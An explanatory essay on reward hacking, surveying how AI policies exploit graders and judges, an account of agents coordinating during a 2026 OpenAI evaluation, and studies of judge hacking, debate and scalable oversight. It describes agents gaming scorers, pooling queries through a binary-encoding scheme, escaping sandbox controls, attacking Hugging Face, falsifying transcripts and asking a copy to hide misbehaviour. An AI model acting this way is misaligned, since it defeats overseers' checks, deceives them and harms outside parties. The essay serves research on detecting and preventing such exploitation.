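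A model without the real grader's code can practise on a substitute, such as a grader it writes from a description of the real one. Practice attempts don't count towards a limit on queries to the real grader. Suppose the model has found many exploits that fool the substitute, and each has an independent 30% chance of fooling the real grader. It needs about three real queries on average to find one that works. If only 1% carry over, it needs about 100. Errors can carry over well between similar networks, as they did between the image classifiers of Zou and colleagues.

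When developers build the policy and the grader from the same model, the policy can stand in for the grader by evaluating its own drafts before submitting them. Li, Wu and Liu's search showed that a judge makes at least some of its errors on text close to what the same model might write. The essay experiment also fits this explanation, but Pan and colleagues always used the same model as author and judge, so they couldn't measure how much of the effect came from shared weights.

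Copies of a model can also get around a limit on how often each copy may query the grader by pooling their findings. In the example with 64 requirements, the copies can number the requirements from 0 to 63 and write each number as six binary digits. Six copies then submit one program each at the same time. Each copy takes a different digit, and its program meets only the requirements whose number has a 1 in that position. Together, the six verdicts give the number of the requirement that counts. Each copy has made only one query, but any copy that sees all six verdicts knows the flaw.

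### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI pooled their findings on a far larger scale. The company was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, among others, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had set up, and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

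The agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Errors in the benchmark had made many of their tasks impossible to pass honestly. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and inferred that the scorer would check how they obtained each flag, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive this check.

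By July 13, when the period under investigation ended, the agents had found no general way past the check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it, so the first cheat would have worked. The agents were like a model whose list of possible flaws leaves out the real one. They had a huge budget and a working exploit, but they didn't use the exploit because they held a false belief about the grader, and they received no verdict that would have corrected it. In that sense, secrecy protected the scorer. It may also have made matters worse, because the agents attacked another company in search of the missing information.

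Pooling let the agents run experiments that no agent could have run alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but believed it would help the group's research into cheating. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale.

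It is less clear how much the cooperation achieved. METR says some of it may have distracted the agents from their goal, and its investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse the transcripts. The incident was also unusual because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the benchmark specifically tests their skill at breaking into software. Agents had used an earlier, unintended message board while the internal model was still in training, so the model may have learned then to look for another.

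Still, the agents' behaviour closely resembles what Turner warns about. Many could already produce the flag but kept working to get the scorer to accept that they had earned it.

### Isolation instead of a perfect grader

Developers might accept that the grader has flaws and restrict the search instead. They can hide the grader's code, cut off internet access, prevent copies of the model from communicating, use a different model as judge and return fewer scores. In the example with 64 requirements, a model that receives only three verdicts can narrow the list to eight, and it must meet all eight to be sure of passing. Six verdicts would narrow the list to one. But a model doing honest work uses the same feedback, so with fewer scores it will also correct fewer of its real mistakes.

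Isolation also has to hold against the model it contains. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models got around controls designed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they did so mainly by finding a previously unknown vulnerability in a service that agents used to install software packages. Some tasks need such packages, so OpenAI had balanced security against usefulness when it designed the controls.

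Someone also has to notice when isolation fails. Agents had been leaving each other messages through this service since May. On June 27, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an evaluation where this was happening, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The company took the service offline on July 5, after a second alert, and resumed cyber evaluations two days later. On July 19, six days after the Hugging Face attack ended, it detected suspicious activity from the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs, and raises the question of whether test environments can keep pace with models that find security flaws by themselves.

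Monitoring may become harder as models improve. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was obvious enough to detect, but warned that a future model with fewer visible faults may have learned to hide them. METR already saw some basis for this concern in OpenAI's reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Even a perfectly isolated model may have learned from its training data how graders usually work, and if it shares weights with its judge, it can grade its own answer to estimate the judge's verdict. Isolation also does not protect against errors that a model can exploit without searching, such as those of Yue and Vance's judge.

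Despite these gaps, a secure test environment is probably easier to build than a perfect grader. The environment has to enforce a limited set of prohibitions, which developers can state precisely and test with ordinary security methods, while a grader has to judge open-ended work. Developers can also use several independent barriers, as OpenAI now recommends, and remove impossible tasks, which give a model a strong incentive to cheat. But a capable model trying to get past these barriers may search for weaknesses as a human attacker would. Isolation therefore reduces the need for a robust grader but requires a robust environment.

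## Whether graders improve as fast as the systems they grade

A more capable policy may find more of its grader's errors, but progress in AI also produces better graders. Exploitation may depend on how far the policy's capability exceeds the grader's (the gap account), or mainly on how good the grader is, whichever policy it scores (the judge account). The two accounts lead to different forecasts of what happens as policies and graders both improve.

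Both accounts predict that a better grader will help if the policy stays the same. If the grader and the policy improve by the same amount, the gap account predicts no change in exploitation, while the judge account predicts less. The predictions also differ for training a new policy with an older model as its judge, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes as a natural path for AI development. On the gap account, an old judge becomes less safe with every jump in the policy's capability, while on the judge account it stays about as safe.

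### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

To tell the accounts apart, an experiment must vary the policy and the judge separately. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the GSM8K word problems and paired them with eight judges. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

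Before reinforcement learning, the two policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The judges received each problem and solution but no answer key, and their confidence that the answer was correct was the reward. Each training step used 64 samples, and runs lasted 150 to 250 steps.

Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. To measure exploitation, Wang set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of right answers before training. If F₀ is the share of wrong answers above that threshold at the start and F is the share later, the fooled fraction is

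h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

The value of h is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. The table gives the average of h over steps 101–150 as the depth of exploitation. Onset is the first step at which h stays at 0.5 or above for two consecutive five-step windows.

| Judge (parameters) | Policy | AUC | Held-out accuracy, start to step 150 | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Depth | Onset |
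|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.5B | 0.885 | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% | 0.37 | 192 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 1.5B | 0.873 | 61% to 61% | 66% to 78% | 0.41 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 0.5B | 0.844 | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% | 0.82 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.5B | 0.842 | 33% to 30% | 60% to 88% | 0.67 | 44 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.5B | 0.829 | 33% to 21% | 59% to 94% | 0.85 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 1.5B | 0.808 | 61% to 59% | 69% to 90% | 0.65 | 37 |
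| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.5B | 0.762 | 33% to 11% | 60% to 91% | 0.83 | 39 |
| OLMo 2 (1B) | 0.5B | 0.759 | 33% to 2% | 62% to 100% | 0.99 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 0.5B | 0.740 | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% | 0.98 | 19 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.5B | 0.702 | 61% to 47% | Not recorded | 0.98 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1.5B | 0.697 | 61% to 44% | 65% to 93% | 0.80 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 1.5B | 0.677 | 61% to 43% | 78% to 99% | 0.97 | 21 |

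The onset of 192 is a statistical estimate, because three of the four runs in that pairing ended before h reached the threshold.

In all 11 pairings of a policy with a judge that have records, the judge accepted more answers after training, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. No pairing's average accuracy rose by more than four percentage points at any check. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress in the earlier pairings. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might have learned little from any grader in such a short run.

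Judges with higher AUC tended to be exploited less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and depth (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was exploited less deeply, but size was a poor predictor of depth across families. With the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy, depth was 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.85 for the OLMo judge of the same size.

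Even the strongest judge accepted fluent wrong answers. In one problem, the task was to find how many pictures three children drew in total. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The total is 41, but the judge gave the answer 0.82 out of 1. In a sample of 220 answers that had fooled the judges, the most common first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem (127 answers), followed by an arithmetic slip (54). None of the 220 relied on a meaningless string like the lone brace.

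The main evidence against the gap account comes from two comparisons that Wang chose before training any policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge. Wang measured the judge's lead over the policy as

logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)].

The gap is 2.40 for the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 1.49 for the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one, with the judge ahead in both cases. The smaller policy reached the threshold 3.5 times sooner than the larger one, or 2.6 times sooner with a lower threshold of 0.3, and its exploitation went about twice as deep. The gap account predicts instead that the smaller policy would take at least as long, because it is further behind its judge. In the second comparison, the policy further behind its judge was again faster, by a factor of 1.9.

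Still, the study could not formally separate the two accounts. The gap is a figure for the judge minus a constant for each policy, and with only two policies the two measures rank many pairings alike. Onset timing correlated at 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.00 to 0.91. The pairings also share judges and policies, so the true uncertainty is larger.

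The study also did not properly test the case that worries researchers most, in which the policy is more capable than its judge. Only the Qwen3 judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the problems itself, almost as many as the policy did. That pairing showed no sign of a gap effect, but Wang compared it with a judge that already accepted nearly every wrong answer, which left little room for a larger effect to appear.

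### A judge weaker than its policy

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a policy that would become more accurate than its judge. The policy was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 66% of the competition-style mathematics problems by itself. The policy started slightly below this level and soon passed it. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

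When the researchers weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, exploitation came faster. They write that reward hacking worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy, which is the gap account. But the policy was the same in both experiments, so weakening the judge both lowered its quality and widened the gap, and the judge account predicts the same result.

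Their remedy, debate, uses the policy's own capability to strengthen the grading. The same model writes an answer as the generator and argues as the critic that the answer is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times. The generator's reward is the share r of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r.

Debate kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. It also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. This matters more than the higher peak because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. With the weakened judge, letting the generator reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the standard judge. In preliminary experiments, critics that did not train alongside the generator were no better than having no critic.

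However, the critic is another optimizer acting on the judge. Without a word limit, it learned to win almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the generator's answer.

In a further experiment, the model quickly learned to classify answers as right or wrong, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth. This suggests that a stronger critic may not be enough, because a frozen judge can limit grading accuracy even when the critic can classify the answer correctly.

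### Unequal returns to capability

The same advance in general capability may help one side more than the other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, describe this with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. If E_G is an overseer's rating in a particular game and E_H is the rating of a model that tries to evade it, the overseer wins with probability

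1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of the time when its rating equals its opponent's, and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. In this model, a player's rating in a game depends on its general capability. The rating is flat until the player is capable enough to take part, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further capability brings no benefit.

Suppose two evenly matched models, an overseer and an evader, each gain 400 points of general capability. If the overseer's game rating rises by one point for each point of general capability and the evader's rises by half a point, the overseer ends up 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time. If the rates are swapped, it wins 24% of the time. The gap in general capability is zero throughout, so a simple account based on that gap would not predict the change.

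The researchers measured these slopes by having language models play four games. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general capability, allowing for intermediate steps in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one.

| Game | Overseer's task | Side that gains more from capability | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
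| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Evader | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseer | 9.4% |

Intermediate steps help only under some conditions, because every step has to succeed. If an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable evader and both slopes are 1, a single step across the gap succeeds 50% of the time, while both of two smaller steps succeed 58% of the time (0.76²). Without that advantage, the single step succeeds 9% of the time and the two steps only 6%.

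In three of the four games, capability helped the overseer more than its opponent, which is encouraging for graders that keep pace. But the low success rates in Mafia and Wargames show that an overseer that is far behind can still usually lose when the slope favours it. The Backdoor Code result also needs cautious interpretation, because stronger evaders were better at writing backdoors that worked but no better at hiding them. In all four games, Engels and colleagues prompted the models to play a role and did not train a policy against an overseer, so the slopes may differ for exploits found through training.

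### Larger policies and larger graders

On the gap account, stronger policies should exploit a fixed grader more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents. Its 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents can see tests of each feature, while hidden tests check whether the features work together as the specification requires. The benchmark measures reward hacking by the difference in pass rates between the two sets of tests.

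Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. Exploitation may not explain the whole trend, because a weak model that honestly tries to combine the features and fails also produces a gap.

Training experiments with larger policies suggest the same thing. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. The reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. A much larger model, used only for evaluation, classified 42.6% of outputs from a 2-billion-parameter policy as reward hacking, compared with 18.3% from a 32-billion-parameter policy. Even so, 54.9% of the larger policy's answers were worse than those the same model gave before reinforcement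 learning.

Improving the reward had a greater effect than using a much larger policy. When the reward also compared answers with a reference, a 4-billion-parameter policy hacked in 16.6% of cases, slightly less often than the 32-billion-parameter policy with the cruder reward. This result favours the judge account, but it covers only one kind of task.

Larger graders are not reliably harder to fool. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on 967 pairs of answers. Each pair contained a good answer and a worse one with a feature that might attract a high score, such as false authority or polished style. A 20-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer in 79.9% of pairs, behind a model with 8 billion parameters (84.1%) and one with 3 billion (82.8%). It did beat a 1.8-billion-parameter model from its own family (70.0%). Among Wang's judges, too, size helped within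 a family but not reliably across families. *HARVE* did not train a policy against the reward models, so its results cover only a fixed set of exploits.

Graders can also improve without getting larger. These reward models compute a score as w · h, where h is the model's internal representation of an answer and w is a fixed list of weights. Liu and colleagues took examples in which the bad answer had outscored the good one and measured how the two answers' h differed. They then reduced the part of w that responded to those differences. This required no retraining, and the good answer outscored the bad one 21.1 percentage points more often on the targeted weaknesses.

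Few studies test policies and graders of several sizes. Wang cites creative-writing experiments by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2025), in which both ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The grader's size mattered most, even when the grader was already far larger than the policy. This supports the judge account, but ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, did not accept the paper.

Neither account covers how readily a policy uses the exploits available to it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as copying answers from the grader's files or altering the code that measures performance. DeepSeek-V3 took such shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and pre-training, but R1-Zero's later training was mainly reinforcement learning. Because the models differ in all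 of their later training, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Capability alone doesn't explain the differences either. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but Opus used no exploits on the standard versions, while o3 used them in 11.8% of cases. A developer who compared only capabilities would have expected both models to exploit a grader about equally often.

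### Fewer exploits, possibly more harm

A falling rate of exploits per task need not mean less danger. The expected harm from exploits that nobody notices is

number of tasks × exploit rate × share undetected × average harm.

Suppose a weak model exploits 10% of 1,000 tasks, 5% of those exploits go unnoticed, and each does one unit of harm. The undetected harm is 5 units. A stronger model exploits only 2% of its tasks, but it works on 10,000 of them, half of its exploits go unnoticed, and each does ten units of harm. The undetected harm is now 1,000 units, although the exploit rate has fallen by four-fifths.

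How often models use exploits depends on the work that developers assign. Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits, so that a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Opus 4.5. The smallest increases could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. In SpecBench, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. If developers give stronger models longer and harder tasks, they may see little or none of the improvement measured on a fixed set of tasks.

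Severity can vary widely. On tasks with over 25,000 lines of code, the worst SpecBench gap reached 100 percentage points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs. Giving agents more steps did not remove the severe cases and often made them worse, so a lower average gap can hide a minority of dangerous cases.

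*Tmax* (2026) describes two clear but mild exploits by a 9-billion-parameter agent after reinforcement learning. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but read the secret key from the program's memory. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then filled in the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, and the agent's written reasoning reflected that it had not done the task properly.

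The measured exploit rate includes only what evaluators catch. In Thaman's benchmark, 28% of exploits came without any stated rationale, so a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would miss them. The detection rules also cover only known categories, so the reported rates are lower bounds. If stronger models replace obvious exploits with subtle ones, the measured rate may fall even when the true rate doesn't. A grader that accepts the incorrect sum 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 is harder to catch in an audit than one that accepts a lone brace, because auditors have to check each answer line by line to find the error.

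### From small models to frontier systems

Exploitation may not change smoothly with capability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) that more capable agents can exploit faulty rewards more, and that their behavior can change abruptly at certain levels of capability, called phase transitions. Tests below such a threshold would not show how agents behave above it. Wang acknowledges that testing two policy sizes cannot rule out such a threshold. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimized a reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion, but they also tested only two sizes and noted that other internal results disagreed.

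Small experiments could also exaggerate the problem. Wang's judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first, while a frontier grader can work through the problem or run code. In the debate experiments, the weakened judge was exploited faster, which suggests that this difference matters. A weak policy also sets a lower baseline for an exploit to beat.

However, small policies can do little of the deliberate reasoning about graders that OpenAI's agents showed during the Hugging Face incident. Wang's policies drifted towards convincing errors that their judges already tended to accept. A frontier model may form and test a theory of how its grader works. If so, the capability gap could matter much more than it did in these 12 pairings.

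The experiments with larger models leave this open. The newest models in Thaman's benchmark date from late 2025, and the benchmark measured finished models without training them against its graders. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and policy had similar architectures and training data, whereas a human or a much weaker model overseeing a superhuman system might fail in different ways. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to train policies of many sizes, each with the same set of judges, including some from the same model family as the policy but clearly weaker.
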